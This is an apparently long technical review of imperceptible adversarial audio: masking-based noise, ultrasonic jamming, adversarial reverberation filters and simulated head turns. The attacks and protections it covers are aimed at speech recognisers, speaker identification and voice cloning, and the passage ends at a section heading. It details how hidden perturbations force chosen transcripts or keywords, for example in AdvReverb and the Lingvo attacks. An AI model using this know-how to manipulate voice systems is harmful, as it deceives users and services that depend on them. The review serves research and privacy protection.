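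The attacker again had full access to the parameters of the target system, Google's research speech recogniser Lingvo. For all 1,000 altered audiobook recordings, Lingvo produced exactly the sentence the attacker intended. It transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without a mistake.

In the listening study, 23% of people said that a clip altered by the new method contained noise, close to the 19% for unaltered clips. When people heard both versions, they identified the original 66% of the time, as they would if they heard a difference in about a third of trials and guessed in the rest. Asked whether the two versions were identical, listeners said yes 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that were identical. This is good evidence that a person who hears only the altered clip won't notice anything, but people could sometimes detect the change when they compared the two versions.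 None of the adversarial examples worked after simulated room echoes were added.

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, made the trade-off between distortion and attack strength explicit. They minimised

λ × (transcription loss) + (1 − λ) × (weighted energy of the perturbation)

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights make energy cheap at frequencies with a high masking threshold. A unit of energy cost about a thousand times less where the threshold was 50 dB higher. Unlike the penalty that Qin and colleagues used, this one charges something for energy below the threshold too.

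Szurley and Kolter attacked their own trained copy of DeepSpeech and got the target transcript for all 100 recordings, with or without the weighting. The weighting lowered the average SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, which means the perturbation had more than twice as much power, but it raised the PESQ score from 3.3 to 4.0 because the noise had moved to frequencies where the hearing model predicted that people wouldn't hear it. As λ fell to 0.4, PESQ approached its maximum of 4.5, and at 0.3 the attack began to fail. They presented PESQ as a way to avoid listening tests, so they had no direct evidence about what people could hear.

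These attacks are now mostly of historical interest. They needed the parameters of recognisers from an earlier generation, and the first two used only audio files fed directly into the recogniser. According to the review of earlier work in *MUTE* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2026), later attacks concentrated on transferring to systems whose parameters are secret. Protective work has moved in the same direction. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) targeted commercial recognisers and those built on large language models. Masking is now also used to protect recordings from voice cloning.

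### Protecting recordings from voice cloning

A voice-cloning system can imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech. Many of these systems use a speaker encoder to turn the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice, and then generate new speech from it. Before publishing a recording, a person can add a perturbation to shift the embedding so that the clone sounds like someone else.

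*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, October 2026) uses the masking threshold as a fixed limit instead of a penalty. The method divides the spectrogram into cells, each covering one frequency in one frame. Cells below the masking threshold can take any value up to it, while cells above it can move up or down by a small margin. After every step of the search, the program resets any value outside these limits to the nearest permitted one, so the search doesn't have to balance sound quality against protection.

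Setting the margin to zero would restrict all changes to masked cells. Xu allowed some change in audible cells because it gave stronger protection, so the changes made in testing aren't strictly inaudible, even by the method's own model of hearing.

The tests used 500 recordings from 100 speakers, four open-source cloning systems and three programs that check whether two recordings come from the same person. One of these programs, ECAPA-TDNN, rejected 95.4% of the clones made by GPT-SoVITS, 98.8% by FreeVC and 99.6% by QuickVC, but only 65.6% by TriAAN-VC. Each perturbation used the parameters of the speaker encoder it was meant to mislead.

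To test a system with secret parameters, Xu built perturbations on three other models and gave the protected recordings to ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service. The checkers rejected 71.5% of the resulting clones on average. An older tool, AntiFake, did better at 81.8%, but its recordings sounded much worse, scoring 2.30 out of 5 against 3.37 for Xu's on a program that predicts listeners' ratings. Xu's method took between one and four seconds per recording, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake at its official settings. Most of that gain came from needing fewer steps, since Xu's method was only about 1.6 times as fast when both used the same number.

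In the tests on the four open systems, the protected recordings had average PESQ scores between 2.36 and 2.86, well short of the 4.5 maximum. All the quality scores came from software, so the title's claim of imperceptibility has little support. Someone posting a video may still accept a protected recording that sounds slightly noisy, but that would not make the noise imperceptible.

*MUTE*, from November 2026, is mainly about talking-head generators, which turn a portrait and a voice recording into a video of the person speaking. Kim and colleagues perturb the recording so that the lips in the video no longer match the words, and they offer an additional objective that protects against voice cloning.

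The method caps every sample of the perturbation at 0.4% of full scale and adds a penalty that steers its energy towards the stronger parts of the original speech. The stated purpose is to make the perturbation harder for denoising software to remove, though loud speech should also help to cover it. But the method counts about three-quarters of the spectrogram's cells as strong, and it doesn't use a masking threshold to calculate how much noise each cell could hide.

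On one set of recordings, the protection lowered a standard lip-synchronisation score from 5.66 to 1.33. Among four generators that hadn't been used to make the perturbations, it worked well against one with a similar design (from 5.69 to 1.40) and less well against the others (from 6.39 to 4.70 in one case). With the additional objective, 44% to 99% of clones no longer matched the original speaker, depending on the cloning system, compared with less than 5% for unprotected recordings. The protection doesn't help if the imitator has an unprotected recording of the same person.

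Kim and colleagues also adapted the older masking methods to this task, with settings meant to give similar sound quality. On the generator with the similar design, Schönherr and colleagues' method lowered the score to 3.75, Qin and colleagues' method to 4.54, and Carlini and Wagner's method, which has no model of hearing, to 3.77. The masking methods had no clear advantage in predicted sound quality either, although their designers had built them for a different purpose. In a study with 100 people, participants chose the MUTE videos as having the worst lip-sync 78% of the time. They did not judge whether the protected recordings sounded altered.

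### Sound above the range of hearing

Sound can also be hidden at very high frequencies. At 17,000 hertz, the formula given earlier puts the threshold in quiet at about 84 dB, but many microphones still respond. A microphone's amplifier is slightly non-linear, so its output includes a small amount of the input squared. If a loudspeaker plays a high tone whose strength varies as 1 + n, where n is a noise signal, squaring it produces the term (1 + n)² = 1 + 2n + n². The noise n then appears in the recording at ordinary speech frequencies, although it was never audible in the room. *NUSGuard* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to stop voice assistants from recording conversations, with an ordinary Bluetooth speaker as the source. This is jamming rather than an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because nobody optimises the noise against a model. *InfoMasker* (Huang,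 Wei and colleagues, 2023) points out that earlier ultrasonic jammers drowned out speech, which takes a lot of energy. NUSGuard instead uses a mix of fast speech in the user's own voice, which is hard for software to separate from the real conversation. When the noise was about as strong as the speech at the microphone, the word error rate averaged over 70% on all four kinds of recording device tested. The range is short, and Qiao and colleagues advise placing the speaker within 20 centimetres of the device. Some volunteers could hear a version at 16,000 hertz. At 17,000 hertz, volunteers half a metre away reported no uncomfortable sound, though they may still have heard something.

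### Where the threshold misleads

The formulas describe a typical listener with normal hearing, but people's thresholds differ, and younger listeners usually hear high frequencies better. The listeners who picked out the original 66% of the time may have heard sound that the model wrongly classified as masked. They may also have heard parts of the perturbation that exceeded the threshold, since a penalty makes excess less likely but doesn't rule it out. The study can't separate these explanations.

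The calculated masking threshold depends on the assumed playback volume. Qiao and colleagues put normal conversation at 60 to 70 dB, far below the 96 dB that Qin and colleagues assigned to the strongest component of their recordings. In their formula, masking falls by only 8.5 dB per Bark towards higher frequencies for a 90 dB tone, but by 19.6 dB per Bark for a 60 dB tone. A threshold calculated for loud playback therefore overestimates how well a vowel played at normal volume masks sounds at higher frequencies.

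As a result, turning the volume down can expose a perturbation. With the 70 dB tone from the worked example, a perturbation of 18 dB at 1,500 hertz is just below the threshold of 19 dB. Reducing the volume by 10 dB lowers the perturbation to 8 dB and the combined threshold to about 3.5 dB, so the perturbation becomes audible in a very quiet room. Turning the volume up can expose noise in a pause, where the threshold in quiet may be all that hides it, because that threshold stays the same while the noise gets louder. Szurley and Kolter acknowledge that their assumed level is only an approximation.

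Their method also adjusts each frame to roughly the same level before computing the threshold. This can make a nearly silent frame look loud, so that the threshold allows far more noise than the frame can mask. In their spectrograms, the perturbation was concentrated at high frequencies, especially when nobody was speaking.

Long frames cause a similar error. Qin and colleagues computed each threshold over 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at their sampling rate. If a vowel begins near the end of a frame, it raises the threshold for the whole frame, including the silence before the vowel. Backward masking lasts only a few milliseconds, so a listener could hear noise in most of that silence. MP3 engineers call this fault pre-echo.

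Correct masking thresholds for each frame don't stop the noise from changing abruptly between frames, which can make the recording sound worse. Xu's method includes a term that discourages these changes. Without it, the noise varied abruptly and the predicted opinion score for recordings protected against FreeVC fell from 3.80 to 2.74, even though the masking limits were the same.

Schönherr and colleagues found music easier to use than speech and recommended it to anyone free to choose, partly because an attack has to override existing speech as well as cover it. People protecting their own voices don't have that choice. Pauses are less of a problem for them, since a pause contains no words to protect. But a live conversation leaves little time for the calculation, because a program has to analyse each frame to determine what it will hide, then search for a perturbation that fits. Xu's method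 takes one to four seconds per recording on a data-centre graphics processor, which is fast enough for a clip about to be published but too slow for a phone call.

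## Reverberation that listeners discount

A room alters every word spoken in it without the search that a masking method requires. Someone sitting across a table receives the speaker's voice directly, then many weaker copies from the walls, ceiling and furniture, and still hears one person talking. A filter that imitates a room can therefore change a recording a great deal without sounding odd. Whether the filter also makes a machine err depends on the exact pattern of echoes, which the designer of the perturbation can choose.

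### Why echoes seldom bother people

Much of this tolerance comes from the precedence effect, also called the Haas effect after Helmut Haas, who described it in 1949. Researchers usually demonstrate it with two loudspeakers that play the same sound, one slightly later than the other. *A Neural Model of Auditory Space Compatible with Human Perception* describes what listeners report as the delay grows. With no delay, the sound seems to come from midway between the loudspeakers. With a short delay, listeners still hear a single sound (fusion) and place it near the loudspeaker that played first (localisation dominance). Once the delay exceeds the echo threshold, they hear two sounds in two places.

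The threshold is a few milliseconds for clicks and several times longer for running speech, which masks its own echoes. Neidhardt, Schneiderwind and Klein (2022), in *Perceptual Matching of Room Acoustics for Auditory Augmented Reality in Small Rooms*, report that the threshold rises as listeners get used to a pattern of reflections and drops sharply when the pattern suddenly changes.

Reflections usually arrive from a different direction than the speaker, so a listener who ignores their direction locates the speaker more accurately. Computer models support this explanation. According to *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, models trained to locate sounds among reflections show the precedence effect, and models trained without reflections don't. On a phone call, the voice and its echo come out of the same earpiece, so only fusion (hearing the two as one sound)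 matters.

In their systematic review *Adaptation to Reverberation for Speech Perception*, Tsironis, Vlahou and colleagues (2024) report that reflections arriving within 50 milliseconds of the direct sound make speech easier to understand, because they effectively strengthen it against background noise. Sound travels about 17 metres in that time, so the first reflections in a living room arrive well within the limit. A single echo at half the amplitude of the direct sound raises the voice's power by a quarter, or about 1 dB.

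Late reverberation makes speech harder to understand. The reverberation time (RT60) is the time reverberant sound takes to fall by 60 dB. In a room with an RT60 of half a second, the sound falls by 12 dB in the first 100 milliseconds after a vowel stops. With an RT60 of three seconds, it falls by only 2 dB, and the remains of the vowel fill the brief silence that marks a "t" or a "k". These consonants become the hardest to recognize, especially at the ends of words, while "s" sounds and steady vowels remain clear. Children, older people, non-native speakers and people with hearing loss have more trouble with reverberation. Even a little makes speech harder to follow for users of cochlear implants, so an echo that one participant in a meeting ignores may make another miss some words.

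### Adapting to a room

Listeners also adjust to the room they are in. In a 2005 experiment that Tsironis and colleagues describe, Watkins made a series of sounds that ran in small steps from "sir" to "stir", and placed each in the sentence "OK, next you'll get … to click on". The two words differ mainly in the short gap before the "t". Watkins could make the test word and the rest of the sentence sound as if they came from 32 centimetres away, with little reverberation, or from 10 metres away, with a lot.

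When a distant test word followed a nearby sentence, reverberation filled the silent gap that marks the "t", and listeners tended to hear "sir". When the physically identical test word followed a distant sentence, they tended to hear "stir". They had used the extra reverberation in the sentence to judge how much of the sound in the gap came from the room.

The review covers 23 studies of such adaptation and finds that it is fast. In one, listeners made fewer mistakes after as little as half a second in the simulated room. In another, the benefit took between 0.85 and 2.7 seconds to level off, depending on the background noise. It was largest, at about 20% better intelligibility, in rooms with an RT60 of about a second, and close to zero when the RT60 was three seconds.

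Vlahou, Ueno and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration of Consonant Perception to Room Reverberation*, tested two simulated rooms near that upper limit, with RT60s of about 2.5 and 3 seconds. Listeners heard syllables such as "ak" and "av" and named the consonant. Their scores improved by 5% to 7% in the first room, but only 1% or 2% in the second, when they had first heard other syllables from the same room. They did worse after hearing syllables from a different room than after hearing the same room. They still identified six of the 16 consonants more than 90% of the time, whatever they had heard first.

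It is less clear how well people adapt when they listen through a single channel, as on most phone calls. Watkins found adaptation at least as strong with one ear as with two. In Brandewie and Zahorik's study, 14 listeners recognised 18% more words in noise after hearing the room first, but only two improved when they used one ear. Tsironis and colleagues could not tell whether the two studies had involved different mechanisms or just used different tasks.

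A perturbation that relies on this tolerance should therefore keep its echoes early, let them die away quickly and hold the same pattern for as long as someone is listening. The last condition is the easiest to break. A program that switches its filter on mid-call, or keeps changing it, removes the consistency listeners need to adapt.

### The smallest change in reverberation that people notice

People can still hear reverberation after adapting to it. ISO 3382, the international standard for measuring concert halls, gives the just-noticeable difference in reverberation time as 5%. In *Difference limen for reverberation time in auditoria*, Tsolias and Davies list earlier results ranging from 3.3% to 26% and report their own figure of 3.2%, based on eight listeners' comparisons of speech and music in simulations of five real halls. For small rooms with an RT60 between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds,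 Niaounakis and Davies (2002), in *Perception of Reverberation Time in Small Listening Rooms*, found a roughly constant threshold of 0.042 seconds, which is 21% of the shortest RT60 and 7% of the longest.

In these experiments, people compare two versions of the same sound. In *Towards determining thresholds for room divergence*, Klein, Amengual Gari and colleagues used a task closer to everyday listening. Four expert listeners wore a virtual-reality headset showing a room with three loudspeakers in different places. Two played sound recorded with one arrangement of wall panels, and the third played sound recorded with another. The listeners had to pick the odd one out, and would be right a third of the time by guessing.

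Overall, the four listeners in the pilot needed a difference in reverberation time of about 15% to tell rooms apart. For castanets, 8% could be enough, but for a single voice they needed 15% or 33%, depending on which room served as the reference. Even when the reverberation times differed most, at 0.39 and 0.62 seconds, they were right only about 80% of the time. Each loudspeaker's position gave it slightly different echoes, which probably helped to hide the difference between the rooms. Four people are too few to establish a threshold, but the pilot suggests that people miss changes in ordinary scenes that they would notice in a direct comparison.

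A headset recording has almost no reverberation, so adding the echoes of an office changes it by far more than any of these thresholds. This kind of perturbation therefore depends on listeners hearing only one version or not caring about the difference.

### Filtering compared with adding noise

Take the simplest possible room, with one echo at half amplitude that arrives after 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples at the usual rate. Each sample of the filtered speech y is

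y(n) = x(n) + 0.5 × x(n − 160).

The change is the delayed copy, which has half the amplitude of the speech and so a quarter of its power. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10 × log₁₀(1/0.25), or 6 dB.

The echo changes the spectrum as well. A tone of 100 hertz completes exactly one cycle in 10 milliseconds, so the echo arrives in step with the direct sound and the two add up to 1.5 times the original amplitude, a gain of 3.5 dB. The same happens at 200 hertz, 300 hertz and every further multiple of 100. At 50, 150 and 250 hertz, the echo arrives half a cycle out of step and cancels half of the direct sound, a loss of 6 dB. At any frequency f in hertz, the amplitude changes by a factor of

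√(1.25 + cos(2π × f × 0.01)).

Engineers call this a comb filter because a plot of the gain has evenly spaced teeth. In a vowel sung at a pitch of 150 hertz, it cuts the harmonics at 150 and 450 hertz by 6 dB and boosts those at 300 and 600 hertz by 3.5 dB. Neighbouring harmonics that started out equally strong now differ by 9.5 dB.

A listener still hears one voice because the echo arrives early enough to fuse with the direct sound. Above about 1,000 hertz, each critical band is at least 160 hertz wide, so it averages over one or more complete ripples. The ear can separate the lower harmonics, so the voice may sound slightly hollow. Neidhardt and colleagues note that strong early reflections can cause audible comb filtering, but people often hear this effect near a bare wall or through a speakerphone.

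Noise at the same SNR would have a quarter of the power of the speech and remain audible as a loud hiss in every pause. The echo, by contrast, stops 10 milliseconds after the speaker does, contains only frequencies that are already in the speech, and gets louder and quieter as the speech does.

If the echo arrives after 300 milliseconds instead of 10, the SNR is still 6 dB and the spectrum still ripples between +3.5 and −6 dB, though the peaks and dips are closer together. But the listener now hears every syllable twice. A limit on the size of the change can't separate the two echoes, so it either allows the obvious one or forbids the harmless one. The limit has to apply to when the echoes arrive and how fast they die away.

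A filter can strengthen or weaken the frequencies in a word, but it can't put sound into a silence except by letting earlier sound ring on. A fixed filter also treats every word the same way. Both restrictions make it hard to produce a chosen sentence, though they matter less to someone who needs only a wrong answer. But the search is small, because a 30-millisecond filter has 1,440 values at 48,000 samples a second, however long the recording is. Each filtered sample also depends only on the speech up to that moment, so a program that already has its filter can apply it as someone talks.

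### Filters designed to mislead a machine

*Privacy-Utility Balanced Voice De-Identification Using Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, designed to stop companies from identifying people by their voices in recordings uploaded to online services. Friends were still meant to recognise the voice, and speech recognisers were still meant to transcribe the words correctly.

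The system computes one filter for each recording by adjusting a measured room impulse response so that a speaker-identification program's embedding of the voice moves away from the real speaker and towards someone else. A small generative network supplies a different target each time, because a company could learn to link a person's altered recordings if they all shifted in the same direction.

Between 98.5% and 100% of altered recordings escaped identification by four programs whose parameters the researchers knew. A speech recogniser's word accuracy fell from 97.2% to between 93.1% and 96.7%. Filters built on all four programs together had a success rate of 83% against iFLYTEK's commercial system and 77% against Microsoft's. The search took 0.63 times the length of the recording on a desktop computer and up to 1.65 times on a laptop.

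Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), much the same team, then turned the method into an attack in *AdvReverb*. The attack tries to make keyword spotters, speaker identification systems and speech recognisers produce outputs the attacker chooses. The team found that a single filter for the whole recording gave too little control over local details of the sound, so AdvReverb divides the speech into phonemes, the individual speech sounds, and gives each segment its own filter. It then overlaps and blends the segments, because abrupt joins would click.

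With full access to the system's parameters, the attack produced the chosen keyword 99% of the time, the chosen speaker 97% and the chosen text 95%. Without that access, it had to estimate the slope of the loss by querying the system. When hidden in music, it then succeeded 93%, 100% and 73% of the time, respectively, but it needed about 2,300 to 63,000 queries per example and the audio sounded worse.

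*Echo* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster targeted attack on systems with secret parameters. The researchers tested reverberation-like perturbations on two audio systems, with different room sizes, distances and background noises, and report that the attack worked both with digital files and over the air. A real room adds its own echoes to those in the recording, so the method models this distortion during the search. Later work uses reverberation to prevent conversations from being transcribed (EchoGuard) and to attack audio-language models (AudioHijack).

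*CLEARMASK* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to protect recordings from voice cloning without adding noise. It first removes a dozen narrow frequency bands, chosen for their effect on the mel spectrogram. Next, it changes the texture of the sound with a program built for audio production. Finally, it selects a short room response and adjusts it so that the speaker encoders of three cloning systems place the voice near that of a very different speaker.

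Wang and colleagues tested the stages separately on three other open-source cloning systems. The checking program ECAPA-TDNN rejected 4% to 11% of clones made from unprotected speech. When reverberation was the only protection, it rejected 84% to 95%, more than with either of the other stages alone. With all three stages, it rejected at least 99.8% of clones from these systems, and 99.2% and 98.3% of clones from the commercial services ElevenLabs and Play.ht.

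ClearMask takes about a minute per recording, so Wang and colleagues built a faster version for live speech, called LiveMask, which leaves out the change of texture and uses a universal perturbation. The user first supplies 150 seconds of speech, from which the program prepares one set of frequencies to remove and one filter. Applying them during a call adds a delay of about 30 milliseconds, according to the paper, which is short enough for live conversation. ECAPA-TDNN rejected 98.8% and 97.4% of the clones that the two commercial services made from speech protected this way. LiveMask changes which speaker a machine identifies, but it does not change the words.

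### What keeps the filter close to a real room

Without constraints, the search would tend towards whichever filter best misleads the machine, and that filter might sound like ringing metal. Each system therefore needs a rule that limits the search.

| System | What the search aims for | What holds the filter back | What listeners judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice de-identification (Chen and colleagues, 2022) | A voice that a program assigns to someone else | A penalty on its distance from a measured room response | Whether altered clips were original |
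| AdvReverb (Chen and colleagues, 2023) | A chosen keyword, speaker or text | The same penalty for every segment, and another on the difference from the same clip in the real room | Altered clips mixed with naturally reverberant ones |
| ClearMask (Wang and colleagues) | A voice that cloning systems copy wrongly | A real response as the starting point, a maximum length of 30 milliseconds and a cap on each change | Clones made from protected speech |

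For de-identification, the quantity to minimise is

(distance from the target voice) − (distance from the real voice) + α × ‖r′ − r‖,

where r is the measured room response, r′ is the altered one and α sets the weight of the penalty. The last term is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two filters. AdvReverb replaces the first two terms with the loss for its chosen output.

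These penalties rightly compare one room with another, but they bring back part of the old problem. Suppose the real response has an echo at half amplitude after 10 milliseconds. Moving that echo to 12 milliseconds and moving it to 80 milliseconds both change two values in the filter by 0.5, so the penalty is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, in each case. Listeners would probably miss the first move and could well hear a separate echo after the second. A penalty with a large weight prevents both moves, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

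AdvReverb left the strong early reflections almost unchanged and altered mainly the weak late part of the response. Longer filters gave it a larger search space and raised the success rate, but lowered predicted sound quality. The method also gives each phoneme its own filter, whereas a real room applies the same filter to all of them, and this difference could disturb a listener's adaptation. The penalties keep the filters similar, so the disturbance may be slight, but the listening test did not measure it separately.

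ClearMask's 30-millisecond limit is based on hearing research by Haas, which Wang and colleagues cite for the claim that reflections with shorter delays mix with the original sound and are therefore imperceptible. But fused reflections still affect loudness and tone, as the 10-millisecond echo did, even though listeners no longer hear them as separate events. Such a short response also leaves out most of a real room's reverberation. With an RT60 of half a second, the sound has fallen by less than 4 dB when ClearMask's filter ends, so the result may resemble a hard surface near the microphone more than a room.

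### Sounding like a room and sounding unchanged

The SNRs measured for AdvReverb depend heavily on the reference recording. Against the dry originals, its examples had SNRs below −4 dB, so the change had more than twice the power of the speech. Against the same recordings filtered with the unaltered room response, the SNR was 30.3 dB for the keywords, 29.1 dB for speaker identification and 18.7 dB for the recogniser. Plain reverberation with no adversarial changes had about the same SNRs against the dry originals, so nearly all the distortion measured against them came from the reverberation.

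The listening test also used the reverberant comparison. Thirty volunteers scored each clip from 0 to 100 for how likely it seemed to be a noisy adversarial example. Chen and colleagues summarised the scores as an equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off score where listeners would wrongly accept altered clips as often as they would wrongly flag unaltered ones. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 0. The rate for AdvReverb was 0.37 (the paper's introduction gives 0.33). At that cut-off, listeners would sort 63% of the clips correctly, only a little better than guessing.

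The same volunteers had also judged older attacks. Their error rate was 0.07 or lower for two methods that limit the size of added noise, and 0.28 for the masking method of Qin and colleagues. The masking test asked listeners to tell masked noise from clean originals, while the AdvReverb test asked them to tell its filter from another room's echo, so these figures don't show that AdvReverb is harder to detect than masking. If listeners had compared AdvReverb with clean originals, they would have detected it much more often by its reverberation.

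Some of the evidence on that point comes from the de-identification study, where 50 volunteers heard an original voice and then a mixture of original and altered clips. They accepted about 87% of the originals as original, but only 45% of the clips altered by the learned filter. The most common objection by far was "obvious reverb", at 39%. Listeners accepted only 34% of the clips from an attack that added noise, and many complained of a distinct electrical noise.

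By the earlier definitions of imperceptibility, the altered clips are detectable, and many are also noticed. They do better on plausibility, because listeners mostly attributed what they heard to a natural cause. People also rated the altered voices 4.39 out of 5 for similarity to the original speaker, which would matter to someone sending a voice message to a friend.

ClearMask has less evidence of either kind. Its 28 listeners judged the clones, and their answers are strong evidence that the protection works on people as well as on checking programs. They rated over 90% of clones made from unprotected speech as the same as the real voice or similar to it. With protection, they rated fewer than 2% as similar and none as the same. The evidence on how the protected recordings themselves sound comes mainly from software. A program that predicts listeners' opinions gave ClearMask 3.12 out of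 5 and LiveMask 3.01, only a little above the 2.82 for AntiFake, which adds noise. The paper also reports much better PEAQ scores of 4.26 and 3.77, against 2.41 for AntiFake. It describes these as listeners' ratings, although PEAQ is ordinarily the name of an algorithm.

### An echo in the wrong setting

Reverberation can sound natural without matching the room a listener sees. Neidhardt and colleagues observe that anyone who saw a church but heard a small, dry room would notice the mismatch. Limited evidence suggests that people tolerate subtler mismatches. In one study in their review, listeners rated the reverberance of a bedroom, an office and a factory, with reverberation times of 0.3, 1.5 and 3.4 seconds. Showing them a picture of the wrong room made no significant difference to the ratings. Some concert halls use hidden loudspeakers to lengthen their reverberation, and audiences often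 don't realise that what they hear doesn't match the room they see.

Those ratings measure how reverberant a room seems, and a person might rate the echo accurately and still wonder where it came from. Being able to compare it with other sounds probably matters more than seeing the room. In augmented reality, a headset adds artificial sounds to a real room, so people can compare them with the real sounds there, and Neidhardt and colleagues expect this to make mismatches easier to find. The same comparison is possible when two colleagues share an office and a microphone and a program filters only one of their voices. When everyone on a call is in a different place, each voice normally comes with its own acoustics, so the reverberation of an added room is unremarkable.

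Sound engineers and acousticians are also more likely than others to notice errors in reverberation, and most people know how their own home or a regular colleague's calls usually sound. The volunteers who judged AdvReverb and the de-identified voices heard separate clips, with no conversation to follow and no familiar room to compare them with. A colleague who has heard the same dry headset every week for a year has much more to compare a call with, particularly if an echo begins mid-sentence.

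## Changes in the direction of the talker

A room's echoes keep the same pattern only while the talker stays still. A talker who turns, leans back or moves the phone to the other hand changes the sound that reaches the microphone, and the listener seldom remarks on it. A program could imitate such a movement, much as it can imitate a room's echoes. Researchers have tested this idea far less than masking or reverberation, and most of the useful measurements come from acoustics and hearing research with no adversarial purpose.

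### What the microphone receives

A mouth sends low frequencies almost evenly in all directions and high frequencies mostly forwards. In *Sound power of speech between 63 Hz and 20 kHz*, Hopkins, Graetzer and Seiffert (2026) measured this pattern, called speech directivity, for 12 British talkers. Each read 720 sentences in an echo-free chamber, with microphones one metre from the mouth. The table gives the average levels at mouth height, in decibels relative to the level straight ahead.

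| Frequency | 45° to the side | 90° to the side | Directly behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 0.0 | −1.6 | −5.0 |
| 1,000 Hz | −0.2 | +0.2 | −5.2 |
| 2,000 Hz | +1.6 | −5.6 | −11.7 |
| 4,000 Hz | −2.1 | −5.8 | −15.4 |
| 8,000 Hz | −2.0 | −10.3 | −20.7 |

When a talker makes a quarter turn away from the microphone, the amplitude falls by about half at 4,000 hertz and almost not at all at 1,000 hertz. *The Role of Speech Directivity in Speech Perception* (Monson, 2025) describes a turning head as roughly a shallow low-pass filter, one that weakens high frequencies gently. The further the head turns, the lower the frequency at which the weakening starts.

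Trine, Delaram and colleagues (2025), in *The role of talker sex and physical dimensions in horizontal speech directivity*, recorded 30 American talkers and found that a narrow range around 700 to 850 hertz is usually louder at the side than in front, for some people by more than 6 dB. They suggest that sound reflected off the chest partly cancels the direct sound in front of the talker, because it travels about 23 centimetres further and so arrives half a cycle late at 750 hertz. The talkers also differed by 10 dB or more at some angles, mainly at high frequencies, so a filter that suits one person's voice may be wrong for another's.

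These figures also don't describe a turned head exactly. As Bellows and Leishman (2022) note in *Effect of Head Orientation on Speech Directivity*, researchers usually measure talkers whose head and torso point the same way, so the figures fit someone who swivels in a chair better than someone who turns only their head.

Doubling a phone's distance from the talker, from 30 to 60 centimetres, lowers the direct sound by 6 dB at every frequency and delays it by about 0.9 milliseconds, or 14 samples at the usual 16 kHz sampling rate. While the phone is moving away, the growing delay also lowers the pitch. At half a metre a second, the pitch drops by 0.15%, about a fortieth of a semitone.

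When a talker turns away, the room's reflections change much less than the direct sound, because the talker still puts the same total power into the room. Suppose that at 4,000 hertz the direct sound is 6 dB stronger than the reflections when the talker faces the microphone. After a quarter turn, the direct sound has fallen by 5.8 dB and is almost equal to the reflections. The total level has fallen by only 3.9 dB, because it includes the reflections. The voice becomes duller and slightly more echoey.

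### What listeners hear when a talker moves

Much of the research on hearing and direction concerns where a sound comes from. The standard measure is the minimum audible angle, the smallest shift in position that a listener can detect. In the classic experiment, published in 1958, A. W. Mills played a tone in an echo-free room, played it again from slightly further left or right, and asked listeners which way it had moved. They needed a shift of about one degree for low tones straight ahead, and several times more for tones towards the side.

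That precision comes from having two ears. A sound one degree off centre reaches the nearer ear about ten millionths of a second before the other, and the brain can use that difference to locate it. An ordinary phone call carries only one channel from one microphone, so any difference between the listener's ears depends on the earpiece or headphones and not on where the talker is. When the talker moves, the listener hears only a slow change in level and tone, and slightly more or less reverberation from the room.

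Listeners on a call can still get some idea of which way the talker is facing. In *Factors influencing the minimum audible change in talker head orientation cues*, Moriarty, Ananthanarayana and Monson (2024) played the same signal to both ears, so their experiment is a fair model of a call. The recordings came from microphones at different positions around each talker. In the best conditions, listeners needed a turn of about 41 degrees to notice the change. Switching unpredictably between four talkers made them 26% worse, and removing everything above 8,000 hertz, which speech recognisers usually don't receive, made them another 22% worse.

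People probably miss many of the 20 or 30 degree turns a talker makes, even when listening for them. But they may do better when they hear the turn happen. According to *Who am I speaking at?*, Neuhoff found in 2001 that listeners judged which way a loudspeaker faced more easily when it rotated than when it stood still. They also did better when it was close or pointed straight at them.

A perturbation can still work if the listener notices the turn, as long as they keep hearing the same person saying the same words. Psychologists call this ability perceptual constancy. There is good evidence for a similar constancy with distance. Zahorik and Wightman reported in 2001 that listeners judged a sound's loudness to be nearly constant as its source moved away, although the level at their ears fell. They attributed this to the room's reverberation, which stays at much the same level wherever the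 source is.

The evidence that listeners can still follow words and recognize voices on a call when the talker turns comes more from everyday experience than from measurement. People follow a colleague who paces while on speakerphone, but Moriarty and colleagues measured only whether listeners noticed a turn, not how far someone could turn before a listener lost words or doubted who was speaking. Listeners probably tolerate less turning when other people are talking. Monson reports that cutting frequencies above 8,000 hertz made speech harder to follow when the talker faced the listener and other people were talking while facing away.

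### Simulating a movement

A moving talker can be simulated with the convolution used for rooms, except that the filter changes over time:

y(n) = g(n) × sum over k of h(n, k) × x(n − k).

Here x is the original speech, g(n) is the distance-dependent gain at sample n, and h(n, k) is the filter applied at that sample. If the filter only weakens high frequencies, the result sounds like someone turning in an echo-free room. To simulate a real room, h has to be a full room impulse response that changes along the talker's path.

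For *FFASR*, a test of speech recognisers on distant speech, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) simulated a moving talker by calculating room responses at points along a path and interpolating between them frequency by frequency. They chose this method because listeners in an earlier comparison had found it closer to recordings of real moving sources than crossfading between responses or jumping from one to the next.

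Suppose a talker makes a quarter turn in one second without changing distance. Based on the figures from Hopkins and colleagues, the filter multiplies the amplitude at 4,000 hertz by 1 at the start, 0.79 halfway through and 0.51 at the end. At 8,000 hertz the factors are 1, 0.79 and 0.31, so most of the loss comes in the second half of the turn. At 250 hertz the factor stays at 1 until halfway and ends at 0.83, and at 1,000 hertz it barely changes. If the talker also moves from 30 to 60 centimetres away, the gain g falls from 1 to 0.5, and the final factor at 4,000 hertz becomes 0.26.

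Leaving out the drift, the SNR at 4,000 hertz is about 6 dB by the end of the turn, the same as for the half-strength echo in the last section. The listener hears a duller voice, and the change may not affect the recogniser much either. Within a 25-millisecond frame, the level at 4,000 hertz changes by about 0.15 dB on average, so every frame resembles ordinary speech recorded slightly off to one side. The training data of a recogniser trained on varied recordings includes many examples of such speech.

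### When the movement would sound wrong

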